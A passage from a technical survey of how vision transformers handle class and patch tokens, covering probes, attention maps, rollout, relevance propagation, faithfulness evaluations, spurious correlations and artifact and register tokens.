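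A randomly chosen patch token therefore classified the image almost as well as the class token, as one would expect if the last block averaged the tokens. This seems to conflict with Raghu and colleagues' finding that probes on single tokens performed poorly, but the set-ups differed. Raghu and colleagues trained new probes on few examples, using a model trained on JFT-300M, a much larger dataset with other labels. Ghiasi and colleagues used a model that already had a classifier for the ImageNet classes. Training the model on those classes may have spread class information across the patches.

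Other evidence suggests that the loss of local information starts before the last block. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained linear probes to detect object boundaries in a classification model's patches. Average precision fell from 0.833 at layer 5 to 0.803 at layer 8 and 0.617 at layer 12, where a network with random weights scored 0.593. Hajimiri and colleagues also found that patch tokens in a classification model grew steadily more similar to the class token with depth. The masking test may have missed a gradual change because it recorded only whether a unit stayed active, not what else the token had come to contain.

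### Reading classes from patch tokens, layer by layer

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, extended the second experiment to every layer. Since all tokens have the same length at every layer, the final classifier can score any of them. For each token they ranked the classes by score and computed

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{rank of the correct class}}{\text{number of classes}},$$

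where the top class has rank 0. With 1,000 classes, a token that puts the correct class in 51st place has a score of 0.95. This score, called class identifiability, rose with depth for both kinds of token, but varied more among patch tokens.

In the last block, the share of patch tokens that ranked the correct class first was 60.73% in the Base model with 32-pixel patches, 67.04% with 16-pixel patches, and 72.58% in the Large model. Chance is about 0.1%. The lowest figure among the seven models, 52.09%, came from a 16-pixel Base model that averages its patches. This is compatible with the finding that tokens in such models are interchangeable, because only the mean has to be right. If one patch scores 5 for "dog" and 1 for "grass", and another scores 2 and 3, the mean is 3.5 for "dog" and 2 for "grass", even though the second patch alone ranks "grass" higher.

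Vilas and colleagues also counted the images in which at least one final patch token ranked the correct class first. In the 32-pixel model, this was 95.58% of images, well above the model's accuracy of 81.71%. They inferred that even misclassified images retain information about the correct class. That is plausible, but "at least one patch" is a form of the maximum rule and gives every class dozens of chances to rank first, so some wrong classes presumably also rank first on at least one patch.

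Tokens for patches outside an object can also carry information about its class. Using hand-drawn outlines of the objects, Vilas and colleagues found that the correct class ranked first for 71.91% of object tokens and 56.24% of background tokens. When they removed the object's tokens from the input, the class could still be identified from 38.68% of the background tokens, perhaps because certain backgrounds usually accompany certain objects. A last-layer heatmap for an animal class can therefore be bright on grass either because information moved there from the animal or because the model treats grass as evidence for the animal.

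Switching off attention between patches reduced the share of tokens that identified the class from 60.73% to 0.12%. Cutting the patches off from the class token made no difference, so in this model the patches get class information from one another. This can differ in other models. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) found in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* that, in a large DINOv2 model, some background patches draw heavily on the class token in the middle layers, before they become artifact tokens.

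A probe may find information that the model does not use in its prediction. Vilas and colleagues trained probes like those of Raghu and colleagues, and in some inner layers the probes were more accurate than the model's own classifier. But when they deleted tokens in order of probe score, the scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the prediction. In *Lab Note*, an informal experiment on five pretrained models, probes found label information building up gradually in the class token from the early layers, but swapping class tokens between images reduced accuracy only when done in the last layers. A feature on a middle-layer class token can therefore rank images sensibly by class without affecting the model's output.

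### How training changes the class token

The experiments of Raghu, Ghiasi and Vilas described above used models trained with labels. Many widely used encoders learn from images alone, mostly in one of two ways. Joint-embedding methods, such as DINO and MoCo-v3, train the model to produce similar vectors for different views of the same image, and usually apply the loss to the class token. Masked-image methods, such as the masked autoencoder (MAE), hide some patches and train the model to reconstruct them, and apply no loss to the class token.

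Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, compared how class tokens in the two kinds of model distribute their attention. They rescaled the class token's weights on the patches to add up to 1 and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \ln a_j ,$$

which is 0 if all the attention goes to one patch and ln 196, or about 5.28, if it is equal on all 196. In MAE the entropy stayed close to the maximum in every block. In the joint-embedding models it fell in the deeper blocks, as the class token concentrated on fewer patches. The contrast is smaller when averaged over all blocks: 5.03 for MAE and 4.70 for DINO, equivalent to equal attention on about 153 and 110 patches.

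MAE's class token also attended much more to itself, so it took in less from the patches. Its patch tokens also attended more to themselves than those of joint-embedding models did. But unlike the class token, they attended to other patches more selectively, which suggests they hold more local information.

To test whether MAE's patch tokens contained useful information that its class token lacked, Przewięźlikowski and colleagues froze each model and trained a linear classifier on three summaries of the image. The third was an average of the patch tokens, weighted by a small learned scoring function. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent for Base models.

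| Model | Average of patches | Class token | Learned weights on patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (masked-image) | 65.8 | 67.8 | 71.6 |
| SimMIM (masked-image) | 54.3 | 51.5 | 62.8 |
| MoCo-v3 (joint-embedding) | 71.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| DINO (joint-embedding) | 71.1 | 76.6 | 75.2 |
| MAE, fine-tuned with labels | 76.6 | 80.0 | 79.1 |

The learned weights scored 3.8 points higher than the class token for MAE but 1.4 points lower for DINO. DINO's class token already selects the relevant patches, while MAE's leaves much of their information unused.

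These are single released models that differ in more than their training objective, so this is not a controlled comparison of methods. The last row is better evidence because it shows the same MAE model after fine-tuning on labels, with a loss on the class token. Fine-tuning made the model's attention more selective and removed the advantage of the learned weights.

### How normalisation separates the two kinds of token

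Class tokens and patch tokens pass through the same layers with the same weights, even though they have different roles. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that trained models treat them differently. They measured the cosine similarity between class and patch tokens before and after each operation in a large DINOv2 model, over 1,000 images. Attention made the two more alike, while the normalisation layer just before attention reduced their similarity to around zero. The similarity became negative in standard DINOv2 and in DeiT-III, a model trained with labels.

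This layer, called LayerNorm, rescales each token to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each dimension by a learned constant $\gamma_d$ and adds another, $\beta_d$:

$$\operatorname{LayerNorm}(x)_d = \gamma_d\,\frac{x_d - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_d .$$

The constants are the same for every token, but they can still separate two groups of tokens that use different dimensions. For example, a class token (3, 0, 2) and a patch token (0, 3, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.31, all of it due to the third dimension. Multiplying that dimension by 0.1, with nothing added, reduces the similarity to 0.004. Marouani and colleagues found dimensions with large values on patches and values near zero on the class token, and the overlap shrank with depth.

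They then trained DINOv2 models with separate weights for class and patch tokens, while still letting the tokens exchange information through attention. All versions in the table below include a change to attention that suppresses artifact tokens. Segmentation is measured by mean IoU over three datasets, depth by average error over three others, and classification by ImageNet accuracy.

| Separate weights for | Classification | Segmentation | Depth error |
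|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.4 | 64.5 | 1.232 |
| Normalisation | 85.1 | 65.6 | 1.178 |
| Queries, keys and values in the first third of blocks | 85.4 | 64.7 | 1.211 |
| Both | 85.2 | 66.6 | 1.165 |

Separate normalisation added 0.05% more parameters and improved segmentation by 1.1 points. The full version added 8% more parameters and improved segmentation by 2.1 points, with no extra computation per image. The gains suggest that sharing weights had limited what the patch tokens could represent, with little or no benefit to classification.

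The gains were smaller for the Huge DINOv2 model, and a Large DeiT-III model did not improve at all. In DeiT-III, segmentation accuracy peaked midway through training and then dropped sharply, which Marouani and colleagues attributed to the lack of any loss on the patches. How local a model's patch tokens are may therefore depend on how long it was trained as well as on its training objective.

### Ranking images at different tokens and layers

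An invented example shows how these differences affect the choice of exemplars. In a middle layer, a feature's activations on four patches are 10, 0, 0 and 0 for image A, and 3, 3, 3 and 3 for image B. Ranking by maximum activation puts A first, by 10 to 3, while ranking by mean activation puts B first, by 3 to 2.5.

Suppose the last block replaces every patch with the average of all four, and the feature passes through unchanged. Image A now has 2.5 on every patch and image B still has 3. The mean still ranks B above A, and the maximum now does too. Neither heatmap contains any information about location. Real last blocks mix tokens less completely, because the residual connection keeps part of each token's earlier vector, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

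The class token's attention can also change which image ranks first, even when the patch activations stay the same. If it gives a weight of 0.7 to the first patch and 0.1 to each of the others, the weighted sum is 7 for image A and 3 for image B, so A ranks first. With equal weights, which MAE's class token nearly has, the sums are 2.5 and 3, so B ranks first.

These calculations assume that a direction represents the same property in every token and layer, which a researcher would need to check. A direction that relies on dimensions used only by patches will have little effect on the class token's score, whatever the image shows. Directions can also change between layers. In *Lab Note*, probes trained for each layer predicted the label from the class token much better than the final classifier did. If the top images differ at another layer, they may therefore reflect a different property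 rather than a different view of the same one.

The most local layer is not always the best place to look for features. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) found that the class token's content lined up best with the foreground in shallow layers, but that patch tokens from those layers were substantially worse for segmentation. A feature in a shallow layer may have a precise heatmap but respond only to something as generic as an edge or a texture.

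## Attention maps as explanations of vision transformers, from 2020

The class token gets all its information about an image through attention, so mapping its attention weights is a natural way to try to explain the model's prediction. Making the map takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the weights. In 2021, researchers found that these maps outline objects well. But a map can outline an object without showing the evidence behind the prediction, and language researchers had been debating since 2019 whether attention weights show that evidence.

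### Object outlines from DINO

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case for attention maps. Its method, DINO, uses no labels. It gives different crops of the same image to two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's output, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, so the student must often match the teacher's output for most of the image using only a small part of it.

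After training, the class token's attention in the last layer often followed the outline of the main object, and different heads attended to different objects or parts. The published maps are unusually sharp, partly because Caron and colleagues divided 480-by-480-pixel images into 8-pixel patches, giving a 60-by-60 grid.

"Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers" measured how well attention maps outline objects. It turned each map into a mask by keeping the strongest patches until they held 60% of the attention. With weights of 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.15, for example, the mask would contain the first two patches. It then measured the masks' overlap (IoU) with hand-drawn outlines from Pascal VOC 2012. A small model with 16-pixel patches scored 45.9% after DINO training, 27.3% after training with labels and 22.0% with random weights. These scores are for each model's best head,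 which a user could not identify this way without outlines to compare against.

*Teaching Matters* (2022) found that DINO was less exceptional than it first seemed. When it applied the same 60% rule at every layer, MoCo, MAE and BEiT, which were also trained without labels, could produce maps that overlapped objects about as well as DINO's. The late-layer maps of CLIP and of a model trained with labels were much worse, but maps from their early and middle layers came closer. Averaging the attention maps of the patch tokens worked about as well as using the class token's map, so object outlines are not unique to the class token.

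Researchers still use these maps to find objects, although *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) describes them as too noisy to use directly. It attributes the noise to training that optimises the class token for matching whole images. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) includes a test that averages the last block's heads, keeps 60% of the attention and draws a box around the largest connected region. All of these studies measure overlap with objects, which does not show that a prediction depends on the highlighted patches.

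### Attention rollout

A last-layer map shows which tokens the class token drew on, but by then each token may hold information from elsewhere in the image. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. For each layer l, they average the heads' attention weights into one matrix $W_l$, in which row i lists the weights that token i gives to all tokens. They mix this with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual connection, and multiply the results across layers:

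$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1 .$$

The class token's row of R gives the heatmap. Suppose a two-layer model has three tokens, in the order class, dog and grass. In layer 1 the class and dog tokens attend only to themselves, while the grass token gives 0.8 of its attention to the dog:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

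In layer 2 the class token's weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so its row of $A_2$ is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Multiplying this row by $A_1$ gives

$$0.6\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.1\,(0, 1, 0) + 0.3\,(0, 0.4, 0.6) = (0.6,\ 0.22,\ 0.18).$$

The raw layer-2 map makes the grass three times as bright as the dog. Rollout makes the dog slightly brighter than the grass, because the grass token got much of its content from the dog.

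The result depends heavily on giving attention and the residual connection equal weight. Without the identity matrix, the same calculation would give 0.68 for the dog and 0.12 for the grass. In a real network the balance varies with the layer, the token and the image, so a fixed equal weighting is a rough guess.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, measured the change in the predicted probability, and correlated this with the class token's weights. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The gain was much smaller on a larger pretrained sentiment model, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

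They also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow from an input token to the class token. The strength of a path is its smallest weight instead of the product of its weights. Attention flow did about as well as rollout in the last layer and better in the middle layers, but its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which makes it impractical for images.

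Both methods use only attention weights. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention alone would spread information, not of how the model's vectors actually change.

### The dispute in language research

Before rollout, researchers disagreed over whether attention weights could explain predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that process a text word by word and then combine the resulting vectors with one attention layer. They argued that if attention explained the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

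Jain and Wallace found weak agreement between attention weights and gradients. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. For a simpler network that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both. They suspected that the recurrent network was the problem, since its vector at each word can hold information about the whole text, while the heatmap assigns the vector's weight to that word alone. Heatmaps of vision transformers have the same problem because each patch token can hold information about the whole image.

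Changing the attention weights often made little difference to the prediction. In one negative film review, the network gave most weight to "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that favoured "was" and left the prediction essentially unchanged, and randomly shuffling the weights moved the output by a median of only 0.006. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words appear to determine the prediction and moving attention away from them changed it.

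Shuffling the attention weights should matter little when the tokens hold similar information. If two tokens support the answer with scores of 3 and −1, moving the weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) changes the weighted average from 2.6 to −0.6. If both tokens score 2, the average is 2 whatever the weights. Tokens may well hold similar information in the late layers of a vision transformer, where many background patches already identify the class.

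Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They argued that a network learns its attention together with its other parts, so choosing different weights for a single text does not show that a trained model would ever produce them. They also argued that a prediction can have several valid explanations, so finding a second one does not refute the first.

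They then proposed tests that take these points into account. In one, they replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrained the network. On a news dataset, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was barely needed there and the dataset was no use for settling the dispute. On the diabetes records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also compared models trained from eight random seeds, because if attention varies greatly from seed to seed, an alternative set of weights is less surprising.

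Wiegreffe and Pinter's most demanding test trained one adversarial model to match the original's predictions on every text while keeping its attention as different as possible. Such models exist, and on film reviews the adversary scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. They then used each model's attention weights to guide a simple network that could not combine information across words. The network scored 0.905 with the original's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversary's. The original's weights had captured something useful about the words that the adversary's had not, although on one of the four datasets the adversary's weights did equally well.

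Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the kind of explanation wanted. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its output. They regarded attention as a reasonable source of plausible explanations but warned against treating it as the one true account of a decision. Their experiments involved a single attention layer. A vision transformer has a dozen or more, so a map from any one layer can leave out much more of how the model reached its output.

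### What an attention weight leaves out

Consider the class token in the last block. If we ignore normalisation and the small network that follows attention, the score of class c is

$$S_c = e_c \cdot x_{\text{cls}} + \sum_j a_j\,(e_c \cdot v_j),$$

where $e_c$ is the classifier's vector for the class, $x_{\text{cls}}$ is the class token before the block, $a_j$ is the attention weight on token j, and $v_j$ is that token's value vector after the block's output matrix. An attention map shows only $a_j$. In the invented example below, the class token gives its remaining weight of 0.1 to itself, with no effect on either score.

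| Source | Attention weight | Contribution to "dog" | Contribution to "lawn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token before the block | – | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog patch | 0.3 | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6 |
| Grass patch | 0.6 | 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Total | | 5.2 | 2.2 |

A model may predict "dog" while its attention map is brightest on the grass, even if the grass patches lower the score for "dog". The map leaves out the value vectors, which affect both the sign and the size of each patch's contribution. The map is also the same for every class, so it would not change if the score to be explained were the one for "lawn".

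Most of the score for "dog" was already in the class token before this block and passed through the skip connection. Earlier layers gathered that information, so no last-layer map can locate it. A map from an earlier layer doesn't show whether later layers amplify, cancel or never use what the class token gathered there. Rollout combines the layers and approximately accounts for the skip connection, but it has no term for the values or the class.

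### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score of one class and works backwards, dividing the score among the inputs of each operation. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input i to output j, and $R_j$ is the relevance already assigned to that output, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j .$$

In the table above, the score of 5.2 for "dog" divides into 4.0 for the earlier class token, 1.8 for the dog patch and −0.6 for the grass. Repeating the division through the previous blocks traces the 4.0 back to particular patches. In the ideal case, the total stays the same at every step.

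Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, adapted this idea to transformers and combined it with rollout:

1. Choose a class and propagate relevance back from its score, so that every attention weight in every head receives a relevance value.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each of the same weights.
3. Multiply the relevance by the gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the heads.
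4. Add the identity matrix for the skip connection, multiply the matrices across layers as in rollout, and take the class token's row.

If $G_{l,h}$ and $R_{l,h}$ are the gradients and relevance values for head h in layer l, the matrix that replaces the attention matrix is

$$\bar{A}_l = I + \operatorname{mean}_h\left(G_{l,h} \odot R_{l,h}\right)^{+} ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and + sets negative ones to zero. Relevance and gradients bring in the values, the later layers and the class. In the example, the grass patch would disappear from the map for "dog" and could appear in the map for "lawn". The identity matrix still treats every skip connection alike, and discarding negative entries removes evidence against the class.

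AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, carries relevance back to the input without a final rollout. Basic LRP suits layers in which fixed weights multiply a changing input, but in attention both the weights and the values change with the image. AttnLRP adds rules for such products and for operations that earlier methods had not handled properly, including softmax. It divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. The dog patch's 1.8 would split into 0.9 for its value vector and 0.9 for its attention weight, and the attention weight's share would continue back through the softmax to the query and keys that produced the weight.

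### SimPool

Another approach changes the model so that its attention is easier to interpret. SimPool, which Psomas, Kakogeorgiou and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the class token with a single pooling step after the last layer. It averages the final patch tokens, turns the average into a query and compares that query with a key from each patch. A softmax converts the results into weights, and the image vector is a weighted mean of the patch tokens themselves. An adjustable exponent gives large values more influence, which places this mean between the ordinary mean and the maximum.

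Psomas and colleagues reported attention maps that followed object boundaries in models trained with or without labels, along with better accuracy. Poor maps were therefore not inevitable with supervised training, and may have resulted partly from how the class token collects information.

SimPool's map also omits less of the pooling computation, because the patch tokens serve as the values, there is one set of weights instead of one per head, and no skip connection carries information around the pooling step. The map still doesn't depend on the class, and a bright cell marks a final patch token whose content may have come from elsewhere in the image. SimPool has to be part of the model during training, so its map can't be used to explain an existing model that uses a class token.

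### Comparisons on medical images and human gaze

In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025), Chung, Won and colleagues compared the last-layer attention map with Grad-CAM and the method of Chefer and colleagues. They trained Base models with 16-pixel patches to detect bowel polyps, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus and bone abnormalities. For each task they used one model trained from scratch and three pretrained models, one with labels, one with DINO and one with MAE. Medical experts drew boxes on 50 images per dataset.

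The study used two metrics. The pointing game checks whether a map's highest point falls inside the expert's box. IoU measures the overlap between that box and the tightest box around the top 5% of the map. The scores below are averages over the 16 combinations of dataset and model.

| Method | Pointing game | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Attention map | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.39 |

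The attention map won the pointing game in 10 of the 16 cases and tied in two, while the method of Chefer and colleagues had the best IoU in 13. The way the study drew boxes may explain part of this split, because a single stray patch among the top 5% can stretch the box across the image without moving the highest point. Some of the differences are also tiny, since with 50 images one hit changes the score by 0.02.

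DINO's advantage did not carry over reliably to these images. On the polyp dataset, the attention map's IoU was 0.67 for MAE, 0.54 for DINO and 0.42 for the model pretrained with labels, but on bone X-rays the model pretrained with labels scored highest. Chung and colleagues recommend attention maps for finding the most important point and Chefer and colleagues' method for other purposes. They add that large boxes inflate the scores and that agreement with experts can mislead when a model relies on spurious cues. They did not test how removing the highlighted areas affected the predictions.

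Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, tried to improve rollout with a statistical filter. Averaging the heads can dilute a strong response from one head, much as averaging patches dilutes the signal from a small object. They therefore compute a separate rollout for each head and keep only values that exceed the head's mean by a set number of standard deviations. They then add up the resulting masks, weighting each by the head's maximum. A second version first multiplies the attention weights by their gradients for a chosen class.

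Plausibility was tested by comparing the maps with recordings of where people looked in 284 photographs of Mexican buildings. The correlation was 0.49 for the class-specific filter, 0.42 for AttnLRP and 0.41 for plain rollout. Faithfulness was tested by removing parts of 5,000 ImageNet images, once starting with the most relevant parts and once with the least relevant, and measuring the gap between the two curves. AttnLRP scored highest, at 8.69, followed by the class-specific filter at 8.33 and the plain filter at 8.05. A random map scored 0.02.

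AttnLRP matched human gaze less well than the filtered maps but was slightly more faithful on ImageNet. Ayyar and colleagues note that its maps often have a checkerboard pattern, which makes them hard to read. Gaze and faithfulness scores do not always conflict, since the class-specific filter matched gaze best and was also the most faithful on the building photographs. Some tests barely separated the methods. For example, on SALICON, a dataset of busier scenes, every method's insertion score was between 0.515 and 0.518.

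### When overlap and faithfulness disagree

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) introduced BiCAM. For each patch, BiCAM multiplies the attention weight by the value vector's effect on the class score, as in the dog and lawn example, then adds up the results over the last two thirds of the layers, keeping the negative contributions. On a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" is the reverse.

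Su and Luo measured overlap with objects after setting a threshold at half of each map's range. For faithfulness they blacked out the 196 patches one at a time, and subtracted the area under the curve with the most important patches removed first from the area with the least important removed first. AG-CAM, one of the methods in their comparison, combines attention with class gradients. The ImageNet results were:

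| Method | IoU | Precision | Recall | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.360 | 0.733 | 0.466 | 0.269 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.203 | 0.911 | 0.218 | 0.340 |
| AG-CAM | 0.521 | 0.830 | 0.628 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM | 0.542 | 0.590 | 0.929 | 0.382 |

Rollout overlapped much better with the objects than relevance propagation did, but was clearly less faithful. Precision and recall help explain why. The relevance map was almost always on the object but covered only about a fifth of it, while rollout covered nearly half but had more of its area outside the object. If the model depends mainly on a few distinctive patches, a map of those patches will be faithful but have a low IoU.

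Su and Luo found the same conflict when they varied BiCAM's settings on Pascal VOC. Smoothing the attention weights more strongly than in the final version lowered IoU from 0.370 to 0.206 but raised faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.490. Using all 12 layers instead of the last eight also lowered IoU and slightly raised faithfulness. They chose the final settings based on how well the maps overlapped with objects, so a user who cares more about faithfulness might choose differently.

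Part of the disagreement arises because removal tests use only the order of the patches, while IoU depends on which patches exceed a threshold. Rescaling a map can therefore change its IoU but not its faithfulness score. For example, if four patches have values of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, a threshold of 0.5 puts three of them in the mask. Squaring the values gives 1, 0.64, 0.36 and 0, which keeps the order but leaves only two patches in the mask.

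Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, compared 11 methods on 5,000 ImageNet images. Their method, GradSkip, uses activations and gradients to estimate how much relevance in each layer belongs to the attention path and how much to the skip path, rather than treating skip connections in a fixed way. It also gives more weight to attention heads that affect the prediction and concentrate on few patches.

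On a Base model, GradSkip scored highest in both the pointing game, with 0.868, and a faithfulness test that subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, with 0.45. Its settings were tuned on ImageNet's validation set, which also supplied the test images, so its lead may be somewhat inflated. The two tests ranked some of the lower-scoring methods differently. In the pointing game, the method of Chefer and colleagues beat Pe-LRP, a version of relevance propagation that takes account of patch positions, by 0.768 to 0.614. On faithfulness, Pe-LRP led by 0.32 to 0.29 when deleted pixels were replaced with the average colour, but the two methods tied when the pixels were replaced with black.

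AttnLRP scored only 0.29 on that faithfulness test and came last in the pointing game with 0.484, even though Ayyar and colleagues had ranked it first for faithfulness on ImageNet. The studies used different removal tests and may have used different model weights or implementations, so a single ranking is weak evidence that one method is generally more faithful than another.

### Evidence outside the object

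Overlap also misleads when the model relies on something other than the object, such as when a classifier recognises a car by the road beneath it. A map that covers exactly the car has perfect IoU, but removing the car might only lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.85, while removing the road might lower it to 0.10.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, found that such cases are common for some classes. They deleted one patch token at a time from the input and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. Deleting a token avoids the artificial grey or black square that most removal tests introduce. They divided the largest fall caused by a patch outside the object's box by the largest caused by a patch inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch was outside the box.

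The average ratio was 0.64 for a supervised model, 0.68 for MAE and 0.35 for DINO, over 26,317 ImageNet images that all three models classified correctly. The most influential patch was therefore usually on the object, but patches elsewhere often mattered too. Some classes had much higher averages, such as 4.83 for ping-pong balls with DINO and 4.99 for space bars with the supervised model. In some images the most influential patches lay on a watermark.

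Some of the evidence outside the bounding boxes is legitimate. A box around a space bar leaves out the rest of the keyboard, which is a sensible clue, and Kang and colleagues found that some ImageNet boxes are wrong. Deleting single tokens can also miss evidence that appears more than once. If either of a dog's eyes is enough for the model to recognise the dog, deleting just one eye changes little, so both appear unimportant.

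DINO's low average ratio suggests that its object-shaped attention maps may reflect the evidence it uses more closely than similar maps from MAE would. But Kang and colleagues compared the influence of patches with boxes, not with attention maps. Testing the maps would require checking in each image whether the patches with the most attention are also the ones whose deletion changes the prediction.

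## Artifact tokens and register tokens, from 2023

DINO's attention maps outline objects, so researchers could use them to find objects without labels. LOST, one method for doing this, gave disappointing results on DINOv2, DINO's successor. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, looked for the reason and found a few very bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps, often on plain background. Similar spots appeared in DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and in OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, but not in the original DINO.

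A few patches with extreme values can determine which image ranks first for a feature and where its heatmap is brightest. How misleading this is depends on what those patches' vectors contain, and researchers have disagreed about that.

### Tokens with abnormal norms

The bright spots in DINOv2 coincided with patch tokens whose final vectors were about ten times as long as usual. The length of a vector is its norm:

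$$\lVert x \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_d x_d^2}\,.$$

In the 40-layer "giant" DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100, while a small, separate group had much larger ones. Darcet and colleagues chose a cut-off of 150 by hand and warned that the right value can differ between models. The norms of 2.37% of tokens exceeded 150, or about six patches per image on a 16 by 16 grid.

Of the six DINOv2 sizes, from Tiny to giant, only the three largest had these artifact tokens. In the giant model, they separated from the other tokens around layer 15, and only after a third of training.

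Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours just after the patch embedding, before any attention layer could mix them. Patches that later became artifacts were unusually similar to their neighbours, as patches of clear sky or bare wall would be. Artifacts were also more common near the image border, probably because people tend to put the subject of a photo in the middle. At some positions, more than 20% of tokens were artifacts.

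In the released DINOv2 model, counting artifacts by position over many images revealed vertical stripes unrelated to image content. Darcet and colleagues traced them to how the training code shrank the position embeddings from a 16 by 16 grid to 7 by 7. A smoother resizing method removed the stripes.

### What probes read from artifact tokens

Darcet and colleagues then trained linear probes on the final patch tokens. One probe predicted each token's position in the grid, and another reconstructed the pixels of its patch.

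| Token | Position accuracy (%) | Average distance from true position | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 41.7 | 0.79 | 18.38 |
| Artifact | 22.8 | 5.09 | 25.23 |

Artifact tokens started out with position embeddings like all the others, so they must have lost much of their position information on the way.

In a third test, they picked one token at random from each image and trained a classifier to recognise the image from that token alone. They repeated this on 14 datasets, and the table gives the accuracy in per cent on six.

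| Dataset | Class token | Ordinary patch | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Aircraft models | 87.3 | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Bird species | 91.3 | 18.6 | 84.9 |
| Car models | 91.5 | 10.8 | 85.2 |
| Textures | 85.2 | 63.1 | 84.9 |
| Pascal VOC | 89.1 | 70.8 | 89.7 |

Using a single artifact token from a blank part of the picture, a classifier identified the car model correctly about eight times as often as it did using an ordinary patch token, and nearly as often as it did using the class token. On ImageNet, the artifact token's advantage over an ordinary patch token was only 3.2 percentage points. Telling similar cars apart may require details from several parts of the car, which a single ordinary patch token is unlikely to hold.

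Darcet and colleagues concluded from these results that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. They found no artifacts in MAE, possibly because its training loss applies only to patches and does not require a summary of the image. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high norms to a small set of neurons.

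### Adding registers

Darcet and colleagues added register tokens to the sequence just after the patch embedding to give the model somewhere to keep image-wide information. Like the class token, each register starts as a learned vector and takes part in attention at every layer, but the model discards it after the last layer instead of using it in the output. Four registers bring the sequence for a 256-patch image to 261 tokens, including the class token, and increase the computation by less than 2%. Text researchers had already used similar "memory tokens" in machine translation.

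Darcet and colleagues trained three models from scratch, each with and without four registers. In the table, the first number is without registers and the second is with them. Object discovery is the percentage of Pascal VOC 2007 images in which LOST located an object correctly.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 / 84.7 | 38.9 / 39.1 | 0.511 / 0.512 | 11.7 / 27.1 |
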